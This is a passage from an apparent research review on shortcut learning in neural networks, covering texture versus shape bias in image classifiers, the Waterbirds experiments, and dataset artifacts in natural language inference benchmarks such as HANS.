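The same analysis predicts that linear networks are equally sensitive to both features, regardless of how available each feature is. This seems to conflict with the results of Puli, Bombari and their colleagues, whose linear models did take shortcuts.

Hermann and colleagues trained their models with squared error on 3,200 examples with 100 inputs. Under squared error without a penalty, a feature's scale doesn't matter, because if the feature becomes four times as large, a weight a quarter of the size gives the same output. For two bell-shaped classes like these, the best linear fit also points in the same direction as the optimal classifier. Shortcut bias is measured against that classifier, so a linear network that comes close to the best fit will have almost no shortcut bias.

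Cross-entropy on separable data and explicit weight penalties both favour small weights, which gives features with large values an advantage. This advantage is especially strong when a model has enough noise inputs to memorise the examples where the shortcut fails.

Unequal groups can create a shortcut even under squared error, as in the spread-out clusters of *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. Assuming that examples lie close to their class average hides this effect. The effect can also remain when a penalty controls the margins, so max-margin bias can't be its only cause.

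The theorem about linear networks is weaker than it sounds, because a network can be "unbiased" in its sense and still have a nonzero shortcut bias. In the example with availabilities of 4 and 1, the linear network's output gives the shortcut's hidden number a weight of 8 and the core feature's a weight of 1 (each weight is a²μ). That network would follow the shortcut nearly every time the two disagreed. It still meets the theorem's definition of unbiased because rescaling a feature changes only the size of its output, not the pattern. The trained linear networks did so well because of the properties of squared error, not because of the theorem.

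### Size and background in images

An object's size is a natural counterpart to amplitude in an image. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each image, encoded one of the two features in each shape's colour, and trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. When the two colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew as the circle was enlarged. With the circle at four times its original area, the network relied more on its colour even when the square's was more predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does, so size alone could bias a network towards them.

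In the Waterbirds experiments, enlarging the bird made networks rely on it more, which fits this account. Blurring the background or adding noise to it had the same effect. Blurring removes fine detail and leaves the broad layout of a scene, so part of the background's advantage seems to come from its texture. This is one of the few results that connect the evidence on backgrounds with the evidence on texture. Hermann and colleagues also found that networks predicting the label "attractive" in celebrity photographs relied excessively on smiling, a secondary feature correlated with the label.

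The original Waterbirds network was pretrained, which might have made backgrounds easy for it to use. In these experiments, the ResNet-18 started from random weights and still relied too much on the background, so the background's advantage doesn't require pretraining. A ResNet-50 with frozen, pretrained layers was also sensitive to changes in the background, though Hermann and colleagues judged that pretraining helped overall. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the two networks also differed in size and only the output layer of the ResNet-50 was trained on birds.

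The background and the bird still differ in too many ways to list, whereas the circle and square differed only in shape and size. Changing the background shows which of its properties affect a network, but it doesn't let researchers state in advance how difficult the background and the bird are to learn, as they can for a feature with seven slabs.

### Transformers and fully connected networks

Most of these experiments used image classifiers or small fully connected networks, while language models are usually Transformers, which use attention to combine information from different positions in a sequence. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared small Transformers with fully connected networks on strings of bits. The feature is whether a fixed set of positions, about half the string, contains an odd or even number of ones. The network has to discover which positions matter, and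 longer strings make this harder. Paren could separately lower the feature's predictivity by making it disagree with some of the labels.

The Transformers performed better on unreliable features but worse on long strings, even when the feature was highly predictive and data were plentiful. The reverse was true of the fully connected networks, which also improved steadily with more data. When the number of training steps was fixed, training a Transformer on more distinct examples could lower its final accuracy because it learned more slowly. This complicates Marty and colleagues' prediction that more data makes complex features worth learning.

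If the difference is general, Transformers could be more prone than other networks to rely on an easy cue over a complex one. Paren's comparison can't establish that, because the Transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used a different learning rate, weight decay and dropout. The task is also extreme, because knowing all but one of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the answer, whereas partial knowledge of a sentence's grammar is often useful.

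### Harm without an obvious shortcut

A preference for easy features might also do harm where no shortcut is available. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, tested this on data with an easy group and a hard group of equal size. Both groups had the same mix of labels, so an example's group did not help predict its label.

They built the groups from pairs of classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. In one case, the easy group required a network to tell flowers from aquatic mammals, and the hard group required it to tell medium-sized mammals from carnivores. They first trained separate networks on each group and recorded the gap in test accuracy. Then they merged the two tasks into one, with flowers and medium-sized mammals sharing a label, and trained a network on everything. The amplification factor is

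k = accuracy gap after training together / accuracy gap after training separately

A k above 1 means that training on both groups together widened the gap. Over 30 combinations of class pairs, Bell and Sagun estimated k at 1.19 ± 0.12 for a ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much smaller convolutional network, but LeNet may have been too weak to do well on either group. In the flower example, the ResNet-18 eventually classified all its training images correctly in both groups, so the gap was in how well it classified new images.

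Photographs of people gave mixed results. Bell and Sagun trained a ResNet-18 to estimate age from face photographs, with equal numbers of images and the same range of ages for each race label. Accuracy was lowest for faces that annotators had labelled as black. All but one of the gaps between this group and the others were wider than predicted from training on each group separately. Gaps measured against the white-labelled group were narrower than predicted. On photographs of household objects, the model did worse than expected on the lowest income quarter, but here the researchers could not match the labels across groups.

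These results show that balancing a dataset doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, and they suggest that harm may not be limited to cues that stop working in new conditions. They are weaker evidence for a link to simplicity, because Bell and Sagun judged difficulty by a network's accuracy on each group rather than by a separate measure of complexity. The difficulty ranking also varied between models, and the distance between the average images of two classes explained almost none of it.

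One of their own tests also fits poorly with the explanation. They added a penalty that holds the steepness of the network's output near a chosen value. They say low values push a network towards simpler functions and high values towards more complex ones. If a preference for simplicity caused the amplification, low values should have made it worse, but every value they tried brought k below 1.

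## Measurements of texture bias in image classifiers

Experimenters can control how easy each feature is to learn in artificial data, but ImageNet photographs already mix shape and texture. Researchers therefore have to alter the images to find out which of the two a trained classifier relies on. They have either created images with conflicting shape and texture cues or removed one cue at a time. These two methods have led to opposite conclusions about the same network, ResNet-50.

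### The cue-conflict test

The cat in elephant skin is one of 1,280 images that Geirhos et al. made for their cue-conflict test. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, covering 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck, and 48 images of textures, three for each category. The texture for an animal was typically a patch of its skin or fur. For a manufactured object, they used many copies of it, such as bottles side by side. They kept only source images that all four networks in the study classified correctly, so every network had recognised each cue in its original image.

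A style-transfer program then merged an object with a texture. It adjusts an image until a trained network's features match the object photograph in their layout and the texture image in their overall statistics. The score, called *shape bias*, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested a ResNet-50 on these images. Its answers matched the shape 11.7% of the time and the texture 48.4% of the time, so its shape bias was 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%. The remaining 40% of its answers matched neither and do not affect the score.

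In the original study, ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The networks also did worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but Geirhos and Michaelis put less weight on that result because networks tend to do badly on any unfamiliar kind of image.

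To see whether they could reverse texture bias, Geirhos et al. repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The new texture is unrelated to the label, while the object's outline mostly survives. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape bias of 81%. Since the architecture had not changed, they concluded that texture bias comes from the ImageNet data and is not a fixed property of the network.

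What a network learned from stylised images also carried over to ordinary ones. The network trained on stylised images had the right label among its top five guesses for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, while a network trained on ordinary photographs did so for only 16.4% of stylised images. The stylised training started from weights already trained on ordinary photographs, which makes the first figure less surprising.

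### What changes the score

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested whether networks learn texture more easily than shape, as they should if texture bias were built in. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting shape and texture cues, using the shape as the label in some runs and the texture in others. The fairest comparison used large letters made up of small copies of another letter, because there the "shape" and the "texture" differ only in scale. Both networks learned to classify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to learn the large letter.

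They then varied how networks learn from ImageNet itself. The table gives the shape bias of ResNet-50 before and after each change.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crop the centre of each photograph instead of a random part | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Distort colours, blur and add noise | 19.5% | 36.1% |
| The same, with larger crops, stronger distortions and longer training | 19.5% | 62.2% |
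| Learn to detect how far an image has been rotated, instead of its label | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Learn to match altered copies of the same image (SimCLR) | 21.9% | 37.0% |
| Replace convolution with attention | 23.2% | 20.2% |

The largest changes came from data augmentation, which alters the training images at random. In standard ImageNet training, the program crops each photograph to a random piece that may cover as little as 8% of it. A small piece of a cat photograph often contains fur but seldom the cat's outline, so cropping makes shape a less reliable guide to the label. Blur and noise make texture less reliable instead, because they damage fine surface detail more than outlines. In the most shape-biased network, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

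The training objective mattered less than it appears to in the table. SimCLR includes its own colour distortion and blur, and a network trained on labels with the same augmentation had a shape bias of 40.4%, higher than SimCLR's. The rotation task raised shape bias mostly by reducing texture answers, which fell from 48.2% to 29.8%. The network became little better at recognising shapes, with shape answers rising only from 13.5% to 14.2%. With the full set of augmentations, shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3%.

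A fixed preference for texture doesn't fit these results, since one architecture can score anywhere from 19.5% to 62.2%. A general preference for easy cues could still fit, because blur and noise make texture harder to extract as well as less predictive. But the networks did extract shape. A linear classifier recovered the shape of a cue-conflict image from AlexNet's last convolutional layer 77.9% of the time, and its texture 65.6% of the time. Shape became harder to recover in later layers, which turn the features into a label.

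Learning rate and weight decay connect texture bias to the work on spurious correlations. Higher values gave greater shape bias, and Puli and colleagues linked high values of both to less reliance on shortcuts. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith suggest that large steps make training noisier and so act like noise added to the images.

### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the method. Style transfer carries over features other than texture, such as colours and pieces of contour, so a "texture" answer may be based on those. It also spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only the middle. Convolutional networks pool evidence from all positions, so the texture's class gets a stronger signal. Finally, the icons people clicked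 on were silhouettes, which may have prompted them to look for shapes.

The textures are also hard for people to recognise. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith calculated from the original data that people told to name the texture were right only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The human score of 95.9% therefore reflects some difficulty recognising the textures as well as a preference for shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, confirmed that difficulty with 88 participants, whose answers agreed at 0.73 for the shapes in the cue-conflict set and only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

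Kim and colleagues also object to the ratio because it gives a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. As they reduced the precision of ResNet weights, the cue-conflict score moved towards shape, even though the networks got worse at using both shape and texture on their own test.

Kim and colleagues' replacement test uses clean images of either a shape or a texture, drawn from 20 categories that people and networks can recognise. It measures how high the right label ranks among all 1,000 ImageNet labels. ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But Kim and colleagues chose shapes and textures that were about equally recognisable, which pushes the score towards 0.5. The test also measures how well a network can use each cue when it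 appears alone, so a network could do equally well on both and still follow texture whenever the two disagree.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy remains, rather than using images with conflicting cues. They disrupt shape by cutting the image into a grid of tiles and shuffling them. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall layout, which they call global shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the object's parts, or local shape. They weaken texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and remove colour by converting the image to greyscale.

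They tested networks and twenty people on 800 photographs from 16 categories. This time the people chose from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
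| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision Transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with little texture but only 28% on images without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Modern training, with longer schedules and stronger augmentation, raised the 28% to 62%. Part of that gain may come from training on damaged images, since modern training often erases patches of a photograph or pastes in patches from another. EfficientNet kept only 24% despite its own elaborate training recipe, so training doesn't fully explain how much accuracy a network keeps without local shape.

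The results depend on the choice of images and scoring. Burgert and colleagues mostly picked photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and they counted an answer as correct only if its probability was above 0.5. When they accepted the network's top answer whatever its probability, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy without local shape and 84% without texture. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it kept an average of 62% with texture smoothed and 24% with local shape disrupted. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. Texture matters more on the full ImageNet task than the 16-category result suggests, perhaps because telling dog breeds apart depends more on the coat than telling a dog from a truck does.

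### Whether local shape can be separated from texture

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations weaken cues without eliminating them, and that no alteration isolates one cue perfectly. By their measures of fine detail, the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture in place. Shuffling also adds hard edges between tiles. To measure the effect of those edges, they drew the grid lines from a shuffled image over the original.

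With an 8-by-8 grid, the lines alone cut the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, and full shuffling cut it to 7%, so about half of the loss appeared without any shuffling. For the modern ResNet-50 on a 4-by-4 grid, the lines alone left 87% of the original accuracy and shuffling left 84%, so most of the loss came with the lines. The lines also interrupt some contours, so they don't measure the artefact alone. Still, the 28% figure probably overstates how much the basic network depends on local shape.

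Shuffling would also harm a network that used only texture. *BagNets* are versions of ResNet-50 that process an image only in small patches and cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. Geirhos and Michaelis report that the top five predictions of a BagNet with patches 33 pixels wide included the correct ImageNet label 86.4% of the time, against 92.9% for ResNet-50. In a 6-by-6 grid on a 224-pixel image, each tile is about 37 pixels wide. Only about 2% of all possible 33-pixel patches lie entirely inside one tile, and shuffling cuts through the rest. A network that did not use the object's outline could therefore lose most of its accuracy in this test.

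The dispute is partly about the definition of texture. Geirhos and Michaelis define it as a region whose statistics are the same throughout. Such a region can contain small shapes, so a crowd of bottles counts as a texture. Burgert and colleagues use the word only for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of parts as local shape. A pattern of scales or feathers could therefore be texture under the older definition and partly local shape under the newer one. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that relies on small regions and makes little use of the overall outline, since ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when only the global layout was disrupted.

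Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that the comparison is unfair unless both alterations destroy equal amounts of useful information. They estimate that amount with hand-designed image features instead of a neural network:

separability = spread between category averages / spread within categories

damage = 1 − (separability of altered images / separability of originals)

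One study weakened texture with an ordinary blur and shape by smoothly warping the image, then compared accuracy when texture and shape were equally damaged. All five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from the blur, which again suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

This reply doesn't settle the matter either, because Jiang and colleagues both changed the alterations and matched them. In their initial test, before matching, four of the five networks already did worse under blur than under warping. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy when images were blurred and 72% when they were warped. Blur also weakens edges more than the filter that Burgert and colleagues preferred, so some of the loss may come from damage to shape. Jiang and colleagues say that their conclusion depends on the alterations, the networks, the dataset and the features they used to measure damage.

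### Tasks in which texture is the core feature

How much a classifier relies on a cue also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images, using five datasets of each. On photographs, disrupting local shape harmed performance most. Medical classifiers depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none. The aerial and satellite classifiers depended most on texture, which makes sense for classes such as farmland and housing. These results are further evidence against a fixed preference, and they show that texture is sometimes the right cue for a classifier to use.

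Networks with a general preference for texture should do especially well on tasks that depend on it, but Şirin and colleagues found the opposite on images of tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces, and on telling AI-generated pictures from real ones. They split each image into frequency components, ranging from slow to rapid changes in brightness across the picture. (This image frequency is different from the response frequency in spectral bias.) They then removed one component at a time from the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. The networks depended heavily on a few of the slowest components, which carry shading and camera effects.

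Removing those components from both the training and the test images raised in-distribution accuracy by up to 10%. A ResNet-50's accuracy at classifying tissue samples rose from 84% to 88%, close to the 90% of a specialised model more than ten times its size. On test images with artificial fog, which mostly alters the slow components, the removal raised accuracy by up to 40%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of objects, it raised in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6%.

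Earlier researchers had looked for such *frequency shortcuts* mainly in standard collections of object photographs, and identified them by a network's heavy reliance on a few frequencies. Şirin and colleagues also require that removing those frequencies improve accuracy on in-distribution test data. This test is stricter because a network may rely on a narrow band of frequencies that is informative. On satellite images, for example, networks also relied heavily on low-frequency components, but removing them lowered in-distribution accuracy by about 1%.

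These results fit a preference for simple cues better than a preference for texture. Shading is a coarse property that a network can pick up from a few numbers, while the weave of a fabric consists of many fine details. However, Şirin and colleagues infer from general theory that the slow components are simpler, and did not measure how hard each component is to learn. Their results also depend on image size. When they shrank the ground-surface images from 224 to 56 pixels across, the slowest component's contribution rose from 28% to 47%, because shrinking an image removes much of its fine detail.

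### Vision-language models

Many current systems learn from images and text together, as CLIP did by matching photographs with their captions. In Burgert and colleagues' test, CLIP came closest to people, keeping 76% of its accuracy without local shape. Kim and colleagues found that OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, prefers shape on their benchmark, although the cue-conflict images mostly did not reveal a clear preference. DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, also prefers shape on both tests, so a model can develop a shape preference without learning from language.

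*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) more directly compares classifiers trained with and without language guidance, using small images in which shape and texture conflict. The classifiers trained without guidance mostly followed texture, while the guided ones shifted markedly towards shape. This may be because captions usually name an object and seldom describe its surface.

A vision-language model connects an image encoder such as CLIP to a language model, so that people can ask questions about a picture. Such models are more shape-biased than the encoders they contain, according to *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026). The encoder's output evidently contains enough information about both shape and texture for the language model to change their relative influence.

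Prompts can shift that balance too. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) asked models to name either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images. Asking for texture shifted the balance more than asking for shape, and neutral prompts often gave about the same result as shape prompts. Accuracy did not change significantly. They also used a program to search for better prompts for two models, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and InternVL-Chat 1.1. It found prompts that increased texture bias more than the handwritten ones did, but its shape prompts only matched the handwritten ones. The search used the test images, so it shows that effective prompts exist but doesn't show whether they would work on new images.

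Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't fundamentally change which cues a model relies on. The models they tested are much less capable than those of late 2026. *Steering What VLMs Should See* extends the question to seven pairs of conflicting cues and tries a stronger method, adding trainable inputs to the image encoder without changing its weights.

A shape-biased model can still rely on other shortcuts. When Şirin and colleagues used CLIP's frozen features to classify ground surfaces, accuracy depended heavily on the four slowest-varying components of the images and fell sharply without them. They suggest that training on captions rewards broad descriptions, which would favour coarse features. Accuracy could also have fallen because CLIP's encoder had not been trained on images with those components missing.

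### Why ImageNet classifiers follow texture

The evidence that texture is inherently easier to extract is weak. Networks learned large letters at least as well as small ones, shape was easier than texture to recover from Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks, and AlexNet's convolutional layers contained more usable information about shape than about texture. But none of these tests used the textures and outlines of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so texture may still be the easier cue there. A good test would be to measure how many examples a network needs to learn each cue from those photographs, as Marty and colleagues did for colour and digit shape.

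There is good evidence that texture predicts ImageNet labels. A BagNet that sees only patches 9 pixels wide, too small for almost any object's outline, had the correct label in its top five guesses for 70% of images. On stylised images, where surface detail no longer indicates the label, the same kind of network reached 10%. Geirhos and Michaelis asked, "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" Random cropping further favours texture by removing outlines from many of the training images. When researchers made texture less predictive or restored the predictive value of shape, the texture bias shrank or reversed.

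The texture's area probably also contributes, at least to the test score. Geirhos and Michaelis ran a control in which they filled an object's silhouette with a texture and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias was weaker. This would happen if the texture's extra area had inflated the original score, and it agrees with the finding that networks favour a circle's colour more when the circle is larger. But the control also changed how the images were made, and Geirhos and Michaelis consider its results harder to interpret. Nobody in these studies varied only the texture's area.

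The best-supported explanation is therefore that texture predicts the label well in ImageNet photographs as engineers usually crop them, and the large area it covers adds to the effect. This makes texture bias weaker evidence of a preference for simple features than the Waterbirds experiments are, because the cue-conflict score has no optimal classifier as a baseline. A classifier without that preference might also label a cat with elephant skin "elephant" if skin was the more reliable cue in its training photographs.

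## Dataset artifacts in language tasks

A model may rely on a cue word, as it may on a texture, because the cue is easy to learn or because it predicts the label well. With text, researchers can measure how well a word predicts a label by counting how often the two occur together. Much of their evidence comes from *natural language inference* (NLI), in which a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, contradiction if it makes it definitely false, and neutral if the hypothesis might be true.

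### Labels that the hypothesis gives away

For two large NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only counts of words and neighbouring word pairs. Although the task requires the premise, the classifier chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI. Always guessing the most common label would score about 35%.

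The workers' habits explain this result. Their instructions included the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", with a sample hypothesis for each label. The entailed hypothesis mentioned animals outdoors, the neutral one had puppies running to catch a stick, and the contradictory one put the pets on a couch. In the finished dataset, generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" indicate entailment, while clauses that state a purpose indicate neutral. "Nobody" and "sleeping" indicate contradiction, since sleeping rules out almost any other activity. Neutral hypotheses also tend to be longer. Even the most predictive words are rare, so the classifier had to combine many weak cues, unlike in Waterbirds, which has a single strong cue.

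Gururangan and colleagues then split the test examples into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). One of the best NLI models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But their classifier got every hard example wrong by definition, so a model that scores 72.7% on those examples must be using the premise too.

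Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the artifacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on NLI data written by large language models. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models produce similar patterns. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found little word overlap between the models' hypotheses and the human ones, so the models were not simply reproducing SNLI.

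### The argument task and the word "not"

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao measured how well the word "not" predicts the correct answer. In 64% of the examples, "not" appears in only one of the two candidate statements, and choosing that statement is right 61% of the time. Using this rule and guessing on the remaining examples would give an overall accuracy of about 57%. On the test examples alone, the same approach would score about 52%. BERT reached 71% from the candidate statements, so it must have combined "not" with other cues.

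Niven and Kao used the design of the task to cancel these cues. Combined with the given reason, the correct statement supports the claim and the incorrect one supports its opposite. They therefore negated the claim and swapped which answer was correct, so that every word in the statements appeared equally often in correct and incorrect answers. BERT, trained on the original examples, averaged 50% accuracy on the new test set, and its best run reached 53%.

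This is good evidence that BERT had not learned to follow arguments, but it does not show that BERT preferred the simplest cue. A model that only averages word vectors scored at most 60% on the original task, and BERT relied on "not" less than that model did. Niven and Kao infer that BERT had learned when to ignore "not" and use subtler cues.

### Traps built from word overlap

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested for shortcuts that depend on both sentences. They guessed three rules that a model might learn from MultiNLI and counted the training examples that supported and contradicted each. The rules are nested, so each row of the table includes the examples in the rows below it.

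| Rule: the premise entails | Example where the rule fails | Examples for | Examples against |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

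They then built a test set called HANS from templates, with 10,000 sentence pairs for each rule. Each rule gives the right answer for only half of its pairs. BERT and three older models, all trained on MultiNLI, were nearly perfect where the rules work, but most scores were below 10% where the rules fail, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

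The overlap rule gives the correct label for 89% of the training examples to which it applies, which explains much of why models learn it. The 261 exceptions are also weaker evidence against the rule than their number suggests, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model can handle those 133 with a second shortcut about negation, without learning word order.

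The near-zero scores exaggerate how much BERT relied on overlap in ordinary text. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested models on MultiNLI examples in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise but the label is not entailment. BERT got 82.5% of these right, compared with 12.9% of the corresponding HANS examples. RoBERTa-large, a bigger model of the same type, got 93.6% and 56.2%. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as certain passives, so part of the failure comes from unfamiliar grammar.

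### Whether ease of extraction predicts the cue

BERT's preference for overlap is puzzling because other researchers had recovered who did what to whom from its internal signals with more than 90% accuracy. Lovering and colleagues asked why fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a task, would settle on the less reliable feature. They proposed that the outcome depends on how many counterexamples the training data contain and on how easily the model can extract the real rule compared with the cue:

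relative extractability = description length of the cue / description length of the real rule

A value above 1 means the real rule is easier to extract. This measure is the closest counterpart in language to availability in the vision experiments.

They first tried the idea on strings of ten numbers with a small recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time. The cue was always the presence of the number 2, which took about 400 bits to learn. The real rule varied:

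| Real rule | Description length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|
| The string contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| The first two numbers are the same | 176 |
| Some number appears twice in a row | 242 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 398 |

For the easiest rule, the network stopped using the cue once 0.1% of the training examples contained a 2 but broke the rule. For the hardest rule, it kept making errors even when such counterexamples made up a large share of the data.

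Besides subject-verb agreement, the English experiments used two kinds of grammatical rule. One restricts words like "ever", which fit in "no girl ever played" but not in "a girl ever played". The other concerns verbs whose object is missing, as in "I know what you recognized". The cues included sentence length, tense and particular words. As with BERT and T5, the share of counterexamples a model needed fell as relative extractability rose, with a correlation of −0.74 for RoBERTa and −0.50 for GPT-2.

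When the real rule was easier to extract than the cue, the models learned the rule without any counterexamples. The cue and the rule always agreed in that training data, so the preference for the rule must have come from the pretrained model, as it would have to if the shared-preference reading is right.

One weakness is that the measure resembles the outcome it predicts. For English, Lovering and colleagues measured the real rule's description length by training the model to tell counterexamples from ordinary positive examples, which is nearly the skill that the main experiment tests. This overlap does not seem to explain the result, because the real rule's description length did not predict the outcome well by itself. Its correlation with the outcome was only 0.48 for T5, 0.44 for BERT, and close to zero for GPT-2, so comparing the rule with the cue adds information.

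Question-answering models show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) used description length to compare shortcuts on four datasets. On two of them, the position of the answer in the passage was the easiest shortcut to learn, except for RoBERTa on one dataset, so the ranking depends on the model as well as the cue. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) compared questions that a shortcut can answer with versions that need more comprehension. The models' advantage on the shortcut versions peaked early in training and then shrank slightly or stayed about the same, so learning the easy cue first had a lasting effect.

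### How pretraining changes the preference

If extractability determines which feature a model uses, more pretraining should make models more likely to use features that matter for language. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt and colleagues tested this with 20 tasks. Each task paired a linguistic feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains "the". The two features always agreed in the training data but always disagreed in the test data. They pretrained twelve RoBERTa models on between one million and one billion words and compared them with the released RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on roughly 30 billion.

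Nearly all the models could learn each feature when it was the only one available, although those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words failed on two of the linguistic features. Only RoBERTa-base showed any consistent preference for the linguistic features, and it still often chose the surface ones. The models needed much more pretraining to prefer linguistic features than to learn them.

More pretraining also made the surface preference easier to overcome. The models pretrained on a billion words switched to the linguistic feature when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the surface feature. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on one million never fully switched. RoBERTa-base's pretraining text was also more varied, which may explain part of its advantage.

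The models strongly preferred capitalisation, but most ignored sentence length, also a surface feature, in favour of grammar even without counterexamples. Checking whether a sentence exceeds a certain length seems to a person as simple as any rule, so labelling a feature "surface" is a poor substitute for measuring how hard it is for the model. For grammatical rules, *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) argues that the training data determine whether a language model favours a rule based on sentence structure or one based on word order. If so, neither rule is simpler for language models in general.

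### A hundred copies of BERT

A strong preference should produce the same choice every time training is repeated, as it did with colour in the experiments by Scimeca and colleagues. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI a hundred times. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top.

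Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MultiNLI examples, so testing on those alone would not have revealed how much the copies differed on HANS. Scores ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%, on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, and from 4% to 76% on pairs with a phrase between the subject and verb, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors".

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the loss has many low points that training could equally well reach, so small accidents of training determine where the network ends up. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) supports this, reporting that the copies misled by word overlap and those that did better lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss divided by regions of higher loss.

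This limits what simplicity can explain. A measure of simplicity based on the cue, the data and the pretrained weights could predict the average score of the hundred copies but not the spread, because all three were the same in every run. Shah and colleagues found that networks relied on different features from run to run when the features were equally simple, so word order and overlap may be about equally easy for BERT to learn in these sentences. But the copies failed consistently on other traps, such as the pairs with passives, where none scored above 4%. BERT's reliance on overlap seems to be strong for some constructions and weak for others.

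### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

A film review that mentions Spielberg may tend to be positive, but replacing the name would not change what the reviewer thinks. The word "not" is different, because removing it from a sentence usually changes the meaning. Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities to separate such cases:

necessity = the chance that the label changes if someone replaces the feature, among examples that have both

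sufficiency = the chance that adding the feature produces the label, among examples that have neither

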